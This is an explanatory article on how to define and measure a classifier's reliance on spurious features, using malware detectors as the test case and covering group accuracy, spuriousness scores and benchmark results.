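# Measuring How Much a Classifier Relies on Spurious Features, with Malware Detectors as the Test Case

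## What it means for a classifier to rely on a spurious feature

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, such as radiographs to diseases or program files to "malicious" and "benign". Developers usually build one by giving a learning algorithm many labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts a model until the model's predictions match the labels. Spurious features are patterns that help the model match the labels but have nothing to do with the task. They accompany the right label because of how the examples were collected, or because the two tend to occur together in the world. A model that relies on spurious features can do well in testing and fail in use, and a range of metrics are meant to quantify that reliance.

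Detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays are a well-documented case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks in the same way as several published systems. The positive images came from a collection gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks performed well on held-out images from these two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from a hospital system in Valencia, Spain. The two original collections differed in the style of the laterality marker, which distinguishes left from right on a radiograph. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the other style lowered them. Swapping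 random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is part of what the label means, such as signs of infection in the lungs or malicious behaviour in a program's code. A spurious feature predicts the label in the available data but is not part of its meaning, so the correlation may not hold in other data. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious feature.

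Definitions of a spurious feature vary, and some depend on the classifier's behavior. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature spurious only once a classifier has picked it up. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious correlations as features that weigh heavily in a detector's decision although experts know them to be useless. For measurement, it helps to separate whether a feature is spurious, which depends on the data and the task, from how much a model relies on it, which can be expressed as a number.

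Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition that compares two environments. They split the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*. With *y* for the label, their conditions amount to this:

- In training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*): the spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core part carries.
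- At deployment, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*): it carries none.

Suppose a set of program files all have equally suspicious code, 60 percent of them are malware, and half carry some incidental mark. In the training data, 90 percent of the marked files and 30 percent of the unmarked files are malware, so the mark helps a detector identify malware. At deployment, 60 percent of the files are malware whether or not they carry the mark, and a detector that still relies on it will classify unmarked malware as harmless.

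If the core part fully determines the label, *s* can add nothing even in training, so the first condition fails. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes the field's standard example, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the kind of bird determines the label and the background only tends to match. Yet the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that models trained on those pictures often use the background. The definition covers these models only if *c* stands for the core information that a model extracts, which is usually less than the picture contains.

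The same survey distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some come from the world, since waterbirds really do live near water. Others come from sampling, as would happen if a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird pictures. More careful collection could remove the correlation between the signature and the label, but the correlation between waterbirds and water would remain in any representative sample.

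### From correlation to reliance

A classifier relies on a feature if its predictions depend on that feature. A feature may correlate with the label, be easy to learn, or be encoded by the model, and these properties are easy to confuse with reliance.

A feature's correlation with the label is a property of the dataset and can be measured without training a classifier. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) built a deliberately lopsided dataset of 4,396 ordinary benign Windows programs and 4,396 malicious ones that had been packed, meaning their contents were compressed or encrypted. The string "QQSV", a by-product of certain compilers, occurred in 3,018 of the benign files and roughly 340 to 370 of the malicious ones. A rule that called a file benign if it contained the string, and malicious otherwise, would be right about 80 percent of the time. Mohammed and Zhang also trained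 a detector on the dataset and fitted a simple decision tree to imitate it. The string was the tree's most important feature in four runs out of five. This is only indirect evidence that the detector relied on the string, because a tree can reproduce a detector's answers using different features. They did not alter the string in a file to see whether the detector's answer changed.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call a feature's ease of learning its availability. They generated artificial data from two hidden quantities, a core one that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that agreed less often, and then made the shortcut larger in the input. When the shortcut was 64 times as large and 85 percent predictive, neural networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little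 of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. So the strength of a feature's correlation with the label does not by itself determine whether a model will use it. Speed of learning does not determine this either. In experiments on bird pictures, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes one shortcut that a network learned faster than the true label and another that it learned more slowly, which an index of early learning can miss.

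A model encodes a feature when the feature can be recovered from the model's internal representations. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, cites work that recovered patients' demographic attributes, which had no direct clinical relevance, from the internal representations of radiology models. The models' diagnoses may or may not depend on those attributes.

Reliance is the degree to which a trained model's predictions depend on the feature. The most direct evidence comes from an intervention, which changes one part of the input and holds the rest fixed, like swapping the markers on the X-rays. Behaviour on unaltered data can suggest where to intervene. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first examines texts that contain a cue but whose true label differs from the label the cue usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts that usual label significantly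 more often on these texts than when the cue is absent, the method then tests the cue on rewritten texts. The second step matters because the cue may occur alongside other words that are what actually influence the prediction.

Zero reliance is not always the right target. Hermann and colleagues point out that when the core and shortcut quantities are correlated, even the optimal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. Their measure therefore subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance from the model's.

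### Why training and testing on one source hide it

Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training. Given *n* examples with inputs *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, the algorithm looks for the model *f* that minimizes the average error:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

This formula doesn't specify which features the model should use. The labels identify pictures of waterbirds but not what makes a bird a waterbird. Training therefore favors any cue that lowers the average error, and ignoring such a cue would make the model less accurate on its training data.

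Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, generated images of four dog breeds against chosen backgrounds. In the easiest version of one task, each breed has its own background in 97 percent of one training set and 87 percent of another; the remaining images show a beach, whatever the breed. A rule that used only the background, guessing at random when it was a beach, would classify about 94 percent of the training images correctly if the two sets were the same size. In the test images, every breed appears against a background that belonged to a different breed in training, so the same rule would get none right. An ordinarily trained network scored 72 percent on the test images, so it must have made considerable use of the dog, though its errors are consistent with partial reliance on the background.

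Theoretical work supports this, at least for small networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a two-layer network whose true task is "exclusive or" (the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on). The data also contain a simpler, spurious cue, which competes with the true pattern during training and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the cue inevitably dominates.

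Developers normally test a model on examples held back from its training data. Those examples come from the same source and carry the same correlations, so a spurious cue helps the model as much as it did in training. Average accuracy on such a test cannot distinguish a model that recognizes the object from one that recognizes what usually appears with it, and can even rank the second model higher. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimization algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values without reordering them does not affect how either performs. A model given all the available features explained 85 percent of the variance on the original test problems but only 23 percent on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features unaffected by stretching explained 45 percent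 on both. The usual test would have favored the first model. This example is unusually clear because the mathematics of the algorithms determines what is irrelevant, so no one has to make that judgment.

Averages can hide reliance within a single source too. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, published in March 2026, gives an example from cancer pathology. Models that seemed to detect mutations in the BRAF gene from tissue images could instead be detecting microsatellite instability, a separate trait that often occurs alongside them. Models were substantially less accurate within subgroups of similar patients than overall. For some predictions, the models scored just over 80 percent, compared with about 75 percent for the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

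A test at a new site is stronger evidence than a test at the old one, but it can miss a shortcut that works at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one of their datasets to the other, so a model that relied on positioning could keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals.

### Who decides what is spurious

The same pattern can be core for one class and spurious for another. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, sorted visual features for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. A mountain is spurious for the class "ski" and core for "valley". A flame is spurious for "matchstick", yet in one of their photographs most of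 the stick lies outside the frame, and the flame leads the model to the correct answer. Across classes, however, they found that spurious features hurt much more often than they helped.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the classifier's purpose as much as on the class. If the task were to name a bird's habitat, the water in the picture would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example from nature, in which the brightness of the night and the range of the tides rise and fall together because the moon drives both. Statisticians call that correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but it is stable enough to predict tides.

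Bell and Wang categorized 287 machine-learning papers by the reasons they gave for calling a correlation spurious, allowing several reasons per paper. The most common reason, given in 44 percent of the papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. Relevance was a reason in 36 percent, harm in 28 percent, and what a human would use in 18 percent. Only 12 papers used causation. Bell and Wang object that researchers who cite generalization rarely specify which new data they mean, and no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. The same objection applies to the two-environment definition, which is meaningless until someone specifies the deployment environment.

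Studies differ in who decides whether a feature is spurious. Singla and colleagues asked five crowd workers about each pairing of a class with a feature and took the majority view, which yielded 4,370 core pairings and 630 spurious ones. Neuhaus and colleagues had one machine-learning researcher label all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person removed the cases on which the two disagreed. Researchers who start from a causal model draw a diagram of which quantities influence which, and use it to determine what counts as spurious.

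Malware researchers usually ask domain experts which features are spurious, and the experts also have to make judgements. Mohammed and Zhang classed "QQSV" as a compiler artefact after finding that its bytes encode four routine machine instructions, but they counted other sequences of machine instructions as signs of behaviour. Their estimate that 85 to 90 percent of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour depends on these judgements. Every metric of reliance depends on similar ones, because someone has to divide the features into core and spurious before the metric can be calculated.

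### Adversarial changes and the families of scores

Reliance on spurious features differs from sensitivity to adversarial changes, which are small alterations that an attacker computes to make a particular model err. A spurious feature occurs in ordinary data and causes errors when its usual link to the label is missing. Training a model to withstand adversarial changes can even increase its reliance on spurious features. Singla and colleagues compared ordinary image networks with networks trained this way, using relative core sensitivity, a score that rises as a model depends more on core regions than on spurious ones. The average was 0.44 for the ordinary networks and 0.38 for the adversarially trained ones.

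The main kinds of reliance scores measure different things. Group comparisons measure the difference between a model's accuracy on examples where the spurious feature matches the label and its accuracy on examples where it does not. Tests on data from new sources, environments or periods measure how far performance falls. Naive baselines show how accurate a classifier can be using spurious features alone. Intervention scores measure how a prediction changes when the spurious part of the input changes. Shuffling scores measure how much error grows when a feature's values are shuffled among examples. Attribution scores add up the credit that an explanation method assigns to spurious regions. Probes test whether the model's internal representations encode the feature, which can be true even if the model does not use it.

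## Which features of a program are spurious for malware detection

Deciding which features of a program are core and which are spurious requires knowing something about what program files contain and how detectors use them. Malware is software made to do harm, such as by stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. A learned malware detector is a classifier that separates malware from benign programs. It turns a program into a set of features, which a trained model combines into a score. The detector flags the program if the score reaches a threshold.

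Drebin, a popular detector for Android apps, is a simple example. Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020), in *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, explain that Drebin represents an app as a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app has a particular feature, such as permission to use the camera. Its model is linear, so the score is a weighted sum:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

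Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if the app has feature *j* and 0 otherwise, and training sets the weights *w*ⱼ and the constant *b*. Suppose that *b* is 0, the threshold is 0.5, and the weights are 1.2 for reading the phone's identifier, 0.9 for sending text messages and −1.8 for keeping a log of errors. An app that reads the identifier and sends messages scores 2.1, so the detector flags it. If the app also keeps a log, it scores 0.3 and passes, although keeping a log is not evidence of whether an app is harmful. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more malware through.

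Other detectors learn directly from a file's bytes. MalConv, a neural network that Perasso and colleagues studied, reads up to the first megabyte of a Windows program. Any byte in that range can influence the score, including bytes that only fill space.

### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis examines a program file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues used both methods on 118,111 Windows programs. Their static features included header values, readable text, the system functions a program imports, and short sequences of bytes and machine instructions. To get the dynamic features, they ran each program for up to five minutes on a virtual machine set up to look like an ordinary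 office computer.

The F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct, was 0.957 for the detector using static features, 0.926 for the one using dynamic features and 0.948 for the one using both. Yet the dynamic detector perfectly separated 465 of the 670 malware families (groups of related programs) from benign software, while the static detector did so for only 242. Dynamic analysis did poorly on other families, partly because many programs did little in the sandbox. In more than half of the families, an average of 77 percent of the samples lacked some of the main behavioural features. A program may stay inactive because it has detected the sandbox or because the server that controls it is offline, so a missing behaviour does not show that the program is harmless.

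### The parts of a Windows program

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Microsoft (2017) specifies publicly. Some parts of a PE file affect what the program does more than others.

| Part | What it holds | Effect on what the program does |
|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | A small program for MS-DOS, the predecessor of Windows, and the location of the PE header | Almost none, but Windows needs the location |
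| Main headers | Processor type, number of sections, creation time, starting point and memory settings | Large for most fields, normally none for the creation time |
| Section table | The name, size, position and access rights of each section | Large, except for the names |
| Code section | The compiled instructions, usually under the name ".text" | Direct |
| Other sections | Data, imported functions, icons and version details | Varies: imports matter, icons rarely do |
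| Slack bytes | Unused space between sections, which must start at fixed intervals | Normally none |
| Overlay | Anything appended after the last section | None unless the program reads it |

The DOS stub usually only prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode", and a developer can replace it. Perasso and colleagues treat the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay as irrelevant to malware detection. Their score compares how much a detector relies on these regions with how much it relies on the code.

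However, a feature's location is only a rough guide to whether it is spurious. The compiler artefact "QQSV" that Mohammed and Zhang found comes from the code section, and its instructions run. Conversely, the overlay can hold material that matters. Some installers use it to store the files they will install, and Mohammed and Zhang also found digital certificates there. A software maker signs a program with a certificate so that others can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since.

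### Android apps and behaviour traces

An Android app contains code and a manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. Drebin extracts eight types of feature from both, including permissions, network addresses and calls to the Android system (API calls). API calls are closely tied to what an app does, since it uses them for actions such as reading a phone's identifier or sending a message. A permission only allows an action, which the app may never take. Some network addresses are part of an attack, such as the address of a server that receives stolen data, but others, such as a link to an app store, may only show where the app came from.

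The package name is the identifier under which Android installs an app. Developers choose it, and it does not affect what the app does to its user, but classifiers can still learn from it. They could also learn from file size. In the data Cao and colleagues collected, the average benign app was between 9.1 and 13.0 megabytes, depending on the year, and the average malicious app was between 3.0 and 5.3. Drebin does not use size, but a detector that did could separate many of these apps without examining their behaviour. Pictures and shared code libraries add to an app's size whether or not it is harmful.

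Dynamic analysis produces a record called a behaviour trace. Dambra and colleagues recorded activity involving files, processes, threads, services, the network, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate their work). Most of the features were names. Of the 60,555 features for file activity, 60,547 recorded file names and extensions, and only three counted how many files a program read, wrote or deleted. Ransomware does the same harm whatever its victims' files are called. Some names may also come from the sandbox rather than the program, so a detector can learn traces of the test environment.

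### Tests for calling a feature spurious

A feature may be spurious if someone could change it without changing what the program does. By this standard, the DOS message, the package name and the contents of the slack bytes are spurious. Researchers can test a feature this way by editing the program and running it, without knowing how the training data was assembled. But some features count as core by this standard even though they have nothing to do with harm. Cao and colleagues found that a function that spares users from logging in again appeared in 50 percent of the benign apps in their training data and 2 percent of the malicious ones. Drebin ranked it twelfth among signs that an app is benign. Removing the function would change what an app does, but its absence is not malicious. Many of Drebin's correct decisions relied on such features, so Cao and colleagues describe it as effectively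 a detector of benign apps.

A feature is also spurious if it predicts the label only because of how researchers collected the data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset in which most network attacks come from one region, so a model learns to recognize the region's addresses instead of the attacks. The same can happen when benign and malicious apps come from different app markets. Perasso and colleagues took their benign programs from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation and their malware from a research collection. In such data, anything typical of Microsoft's files predicts that a program is benign.

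Changing the mix of programs can expose these cues. When Mohammed and Zhang used packed files for 40 percent of the benign programs instead of none, fragments of digital certificates replaced "QQSV" as the top-ranked feature in all five runs. This suggests that the importance of "QQSV" depended heavily on the original mix. The right mix depends on the programs a detector will scan in use, and this comparison doesn't identify it. Arp and colleagues note that statistical corrections for biased sampling require the probability of selecting each example, which security researchers rarely know.

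A feature may also count as spurious if it stops predicting over time. If the malware in a dataset is newer than the benign software, a detector can tell them apart by the creation time in the header, but this will fail once all incoming programs are new. Core features can also stop predicting, however. Sending stolen passwords to a criminal's server is malicious behaviour, but the server's address stops being useful once the criminal moves to another one. A loss of predictive power is therefore a reason to investigate a feature, but does not show that it was spurious.

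### Packing and other disputed evidence

These tests give conflicting answers for packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. Packing doesn't change what the program does, so it is spurious by the first test. But its association with malware is not just a product of data collection. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues) examined files that a security company had analysed for its customers over three years. About 75 percent of the malicious files were packed, compared with at most 50 percent of the benign ones in any quarter. The paper also cites an earlier study of software downloads that found a much smaller gap, 58 percent against 54 percent. Packing is therefore some evidence of malware, but how strong it is depends on where the files come from.

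Whether packing remains useful evidence of malware depends on what the detector has learned about it. Aghakhani and colleagues found that packers preserve some information about the original program. A detector trained on both packed malware and packed benign files used this information to keep its error rates fairly low, although it did not necessarily describe the program's behaviour. When they tested the detector on a packer left out of training, it wrongly flagged between 44 and 83 percent of the benign files for three of the packers. Dambra and colleagues found no correlation between packing and accuracy, but that does not rule out reliance on packing. A detector that treated every packed file as malicious would classify packed malware correctly and packed benign software incorrectly.

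Whether digital signatures are spurious is also disputed. Removing one does not change how the program's code works, and Mohammed and Zhang counted certificate fragments as artefacts. In the dataset where certificates ranked first, one fragment occurred in about 63 percent of the benign files and 4 percent of the malicious files. A valid signature from a known publisher is reasonable evidence that a program is benign, but the detector had only fragments, which cannot show whether a signature is valid or who the publisher is. Some of the features that Mohammed and Zhang counted as unrelated to malicious behaviour are therefore imperfect proxies for legitimate evidence.

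GrammaTech (2026), a software-analysis company, found that the quality of a program's disassembly (the translation of machine code back into readable instructions) is itself a sign of malware. But code that is hard to translate isn't necessarily harmful, since legitimate companies also disguise their code to protect it from copying.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the detector's purpose, so Arp and colleagues recommend defining the objective in advance. If the objective is to recognize malicious behaviour, packing is spurious. A security team could still reasonably use it to decide which files to inspect first, but automatically deleting every packed file would be much harder to justify.

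### Why reliance matters more for malware

Malware writers have a motive to avoid detection, whereas nobody arranges the backgrounds of bird pictures to mislead a classifier. Malware writers also control many of the features that a detector uses, and they can change a spurious one without giving up the harmful behaviour. A correlation that holds in today's data may therefore disappear because detectors rely on it. Arp and colleagues add that a model relying on only a few features may be easier to evade.

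Even a low false-positive rate can also produce many false alarms, because malware is usually rare among the programs that a detector examines. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99 percent of malicious cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of benign ones. With 100 benign cases for every malicious one, it raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

When a detector relies on a spurious feature, its false positives are concentrated among benign programs that have that feature. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a new Windows 10 installation, packed them with a commercial tool that legitimate software companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. More than ten products flagged 564 of the programs as malicious. Six of the products used machine learning on static features, and at least five of those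 six flagged 553 of the programs.

Mistakes like these can also get into training and test data. Many researchers label a program by counting how many antivirus products flag it. If those products flag benign programs for being packed, the programs enter the dataset labeled as malware. A new detector that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct, so its accuracy on that dataset cannot reveal the problem.

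### How common the problem is in security research

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published at leading security conferences over ten years. Two reviewers assessed each paper, with a third available to settle disputes, and they gave the papers' authors the benefit of the doubt. They judged that six papers (20 percent) had spurious correlations. They could not judge some of the others, which included no attempt to explain what their models used, so the true share may be higher. Only six of the 30 papers were about malware detection. The rest covered subjects such as network intrusion and software vulnerabilities, so the 20 percent is not an estimate for malware detectors.

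In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) similarly reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on large language models in security. They put the share affected by spurious correlations at 31 percent, but this is not directly comparable with the earlier figure. It covers 22 papers, including four where the problem was present, one where it was partly present and 17 where it was only likely. Just two of the 22 discussed it. Evertz and colleagues also cite a study of models that detect software vulnerabilities. The models could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, yet they achieved top benchmark scores even after the researchers removed the code's structure.

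## Comparing accuracy between groups of test cases

Average accuracy can hide reliance on a spurious feature, or cue, because the test cases that follow the correlation between cue and label usually outnumber those that break it. Evaluators therefore often group test cases by label and by whether the cue is present, then measure accuracy separately for each group. If the cue is packing, the four groups are packed malware, unpacked malware, packed benign programs and unpacked benign programs.

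The groups are rarely equal in size. In the dataset where Mohammed and Zhang found "QQSV", benign files with the string and malicious files without it are the majority groups, because they follow the correlation. A detector that relies on the string should do worse on the other two, the minority groups.

### Worst-group accuracy and the gap

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, judged classifiers by their worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

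worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct predictions in *g* / cases in *g*)

This can change a comparison. In an invented example, detectors A and B are tested on a set that is half malware and half benign programs, with a cue that is more common in the malware.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with the cue | 98% | 92% |
| Malware without the cue | 70% | 88% |
| Benign programs without the cue | 99% | 95% |
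| Benign programs with the cue | 80% | 93% |
| Average if 90% of each class follows the correlation | 96.2% | 93.2% |
| Average if all groups are equal in size | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 88% |
| Gap between the 90% average and the worst group | 26.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Gap between the equal-group average and the worst group | 16.8 points | 4.0 points |

When 90 percent of each class follows the correlation, A is right on 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 percent of the malware and 97.1 percent of the benign programs, and its average accuracy is higher than B's. B has the higher average when the groups are equal in size, and the two averages are the same when about 76 percent of each class follows the correlation. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on these proportions, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy does, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without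 the weights used in the average. In Waterbirds, the bird dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built, the groups have different proportions in the training and test images. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) therefore weights the group accuracies by their training proportions when it calculates the average.

Worst-group accuracy also ignores how common each group is in practice. If one benign program in ten has the cue, A wrongly flags 2.9 percent of benign programs and B wrongly flags 5.2 percent. A company that scans mostly benign software could reasonably prefer A until attackers learn to leave out the cue. A would then miss 30 percent of their malware, compared with 12 percent for B.

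Several related scores use the same four numbers. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists the plain average of the group accuracies and the accuracy on cases that conflict with the correlation. If the two minority groups are equal in size, accuracy on the conflicting cases is 75 percent for A and 90.5 percent for B. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) subtracts accuracy on a balanced test set from accuracy on the ordinary one, which would give 9.4 points for A and 1.2 for B. It also reports accuracy on the smallest training group, since that group may not be the one with the lowest accuracy.

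Malware studies seldom report worst-group accuracy, but some of their results can be converted to group accuracies. For example, Aghakhani and colleagues counted their detector's false alarms on benign files packed with three unfamiliar packers. Its accuracy on these groups was between 17 and 56 percent, depending on the packer.

### Results on image benchmarks

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training to produce a network with 97.3 percent average test accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0 percent on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair color and the cue is gender, average accuracy was 94.8 percent and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent. Both networks classified at least 99.9 percent of every group correctly on the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images showed waterbirds on land, few enough for a large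 network to memorize. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same pattern of perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy in minority groups. Group scores are therefore informative only on held-out data.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimize the error on the worst group instead of the average error, a method called group DRO. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0 percent. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists higher figures of 91.6 percent for group DRO and 92.3 percent for a method that retrains only a network's last layer. The method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) stays above 90 percent even when every training image follows the correlation, leaving no minority groups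 in the training data.

High scores on a benchmark with one cue are weak evidence of how models perform when they face several cues at once. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that classify pictures by matching them to written descriptions. In one of their tests, UrbanCars, the models classify a car as an urban or a country type, and both the background and an object beside the car vary between pictures. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups, and each further two-valued cue would double the number.

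Three of the 194 models had similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 83.0, 83.1 and 85.0 percent, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 31.2, 86.4 and 73.6 percent. Across all 194, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy was 0.68 for CelebA and 0.27 for UrbanCars. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

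### Spuriousness scores

A low accuracy on the minority groups is hard to interpret without knowing what a model that ignores the cue would achieve. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, build that comparison into a spuriousness score:

spuriousness score = |1 − Acc(minority group) / Acc\*(minority group)|

Here the minority group contains all the cases that break the correlation, Acc is the accuracy of the model under test, and Acc\* is the accuracy of a clean classifier that does not use the cue. A score of 0 means the two are equally accurate. If a clean detector were right on 90 percent of the minority cases in the invented example, A would score |1 − 75/90| = 0.17 and B would score 0.01.

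To get a clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues train on a subset of the data in which the cue always has the same value, such as only programs without it, so the classifier cannot learn to link the cue to the label. But it has fewer examples to learn from, and half of the minority group has a cue value absent from the training data. A detector trained only on unpacked files may do badly on packed ones simply because they are unfamiliar. If the clean detector reached only 80 percent, A would score 0.06 and B 0.13. B would then look more reliant on the cue, because the formula counts any difference from the clean classifier, including an improvement.

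Kumar and colleagues checked the spuriousness score on artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the cue was sentence length. They could change the cue directly and measure how far the model's predicted probability moved. The correlation between this shift in probability and the score was 0.83, which is good support for the score in a simple, controlled setting.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use the same name for a different score, which they calculate for one class and one attribute at a time:

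score = tanh(|log(accuracy with the attribute / accuracy without it)|)

The logarithm gives a ratio and its inverse the same magnitude, and tanh compresses the result to between 0 and 1. Detector A would score 0.32 for malware and 0.21 for benign programs, and B would score 0.04 and 0.02. The method doesn't require a clean classifier or a list of attributes prepared in advance. Zheng and colleagues have another model write a caption for each image, then use the nouns and adjectives as attributes.

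Zheng and colleagues calculate the score on training images because they use it to guide retraining, which makes it a poor choice for a final evaluation. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds was almost perfect on every training group, so its score for the background would have been close to 0 despite its 60 percent accuracy on the worst test group. Zheng and colleagues also set the score to 0 when all or none of the images in a class have the attribute, reasoning that an attribute found in every image may be part of the object itself. Under the same rule, a cue that appeared in every malware sample would get 0 for the malware class, although a detector would be very likely to learn it.

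### Measuring without group labels

Most datasets do not record which cases have a cue. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoid having people label every image by ranking the images in each class according to how strongly spurious cues appear in them. They start with a trained network and the internal features that contribute most to its predictions for each class. People look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and judge whether it responds to the object or to something spurious, such as the water around an otter. An image's spuriosity is its average activation on the spurious features, after standardizing each one within the class:

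spuriosity(*x*) = average over spurious features *i* of (*r*ᵢ(*x*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i* on image *x*, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation in that class. The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images in a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. With ten images at each end, one mistake changes a class's gap by ten points, so the average over many classes is much more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

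Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy gaps for 357 ImageNet classes and 89 models of the time, and every model was less accurate without the cues. The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and models tended to have large gaps on the same classes. This suggests that the training data influenced the gaps more than the choice of model did.

In 15.7 percent of the classes, however, models did better without the cue. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 percentage points lower for the images with the strongest cue, because these often showed most of a car and the models classified them as cars. The models may well have used the car body in both cases, so a negative gap does not rule out reliance on the cue. Averaging the gaps can also hide reliance, since negative gaps cancel positive ones.

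*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for cues that affect chatbots that accept images. A language model suggests up to 32 objects or backgrounds that might accompany a target object, and a separate detector ranks the images by the presence of each one. The chatbot then answers yes-or-no questions about whether the target is present in the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking. On everyday photographs from the COCO collection, Qwen3.5, a model released in 2026, recognized 96.9 percent of objects with the strongest cue present and 86.4 percent without it. In images that did not contain the target, Qwen3.5 wrongly reported it in 6.8 percent of those with the cue and 0.3 percent of those without.

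These gaps are partly a result of selection, because the method keeps the cue with the largest gap for each object. If a model recognized an object in 90 percent of images regardless of the cue, the difference between two random sets of 50 images would still have a standard error of about six points, and the largest of many such differences would usually be well above zero. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the effects were real. They also warn against using the results to compare models directly. Each model is scored on its own worst cues, so the tests may differ between models.

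Neuhaus and colleagues built a fixed test set of images that show a cue without the object it is associated with, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The set has 75 images for each of 100 cues. For each class, they compare the class probability a model assigns to these images with the one it assigns to real examples of the class. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real example gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen cue-only image. The AUC is 1 if the model always separates the two groups and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

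An ordinary test set can miss this kind of error if it has no images of feeders without hummingbirds. But Neuhaus and colleagues kept only images that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong, so their images are not a random sample of such scenes. Scores on these images are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will fail in use, and even the comparison is somewhat unfair to those four classifiers.

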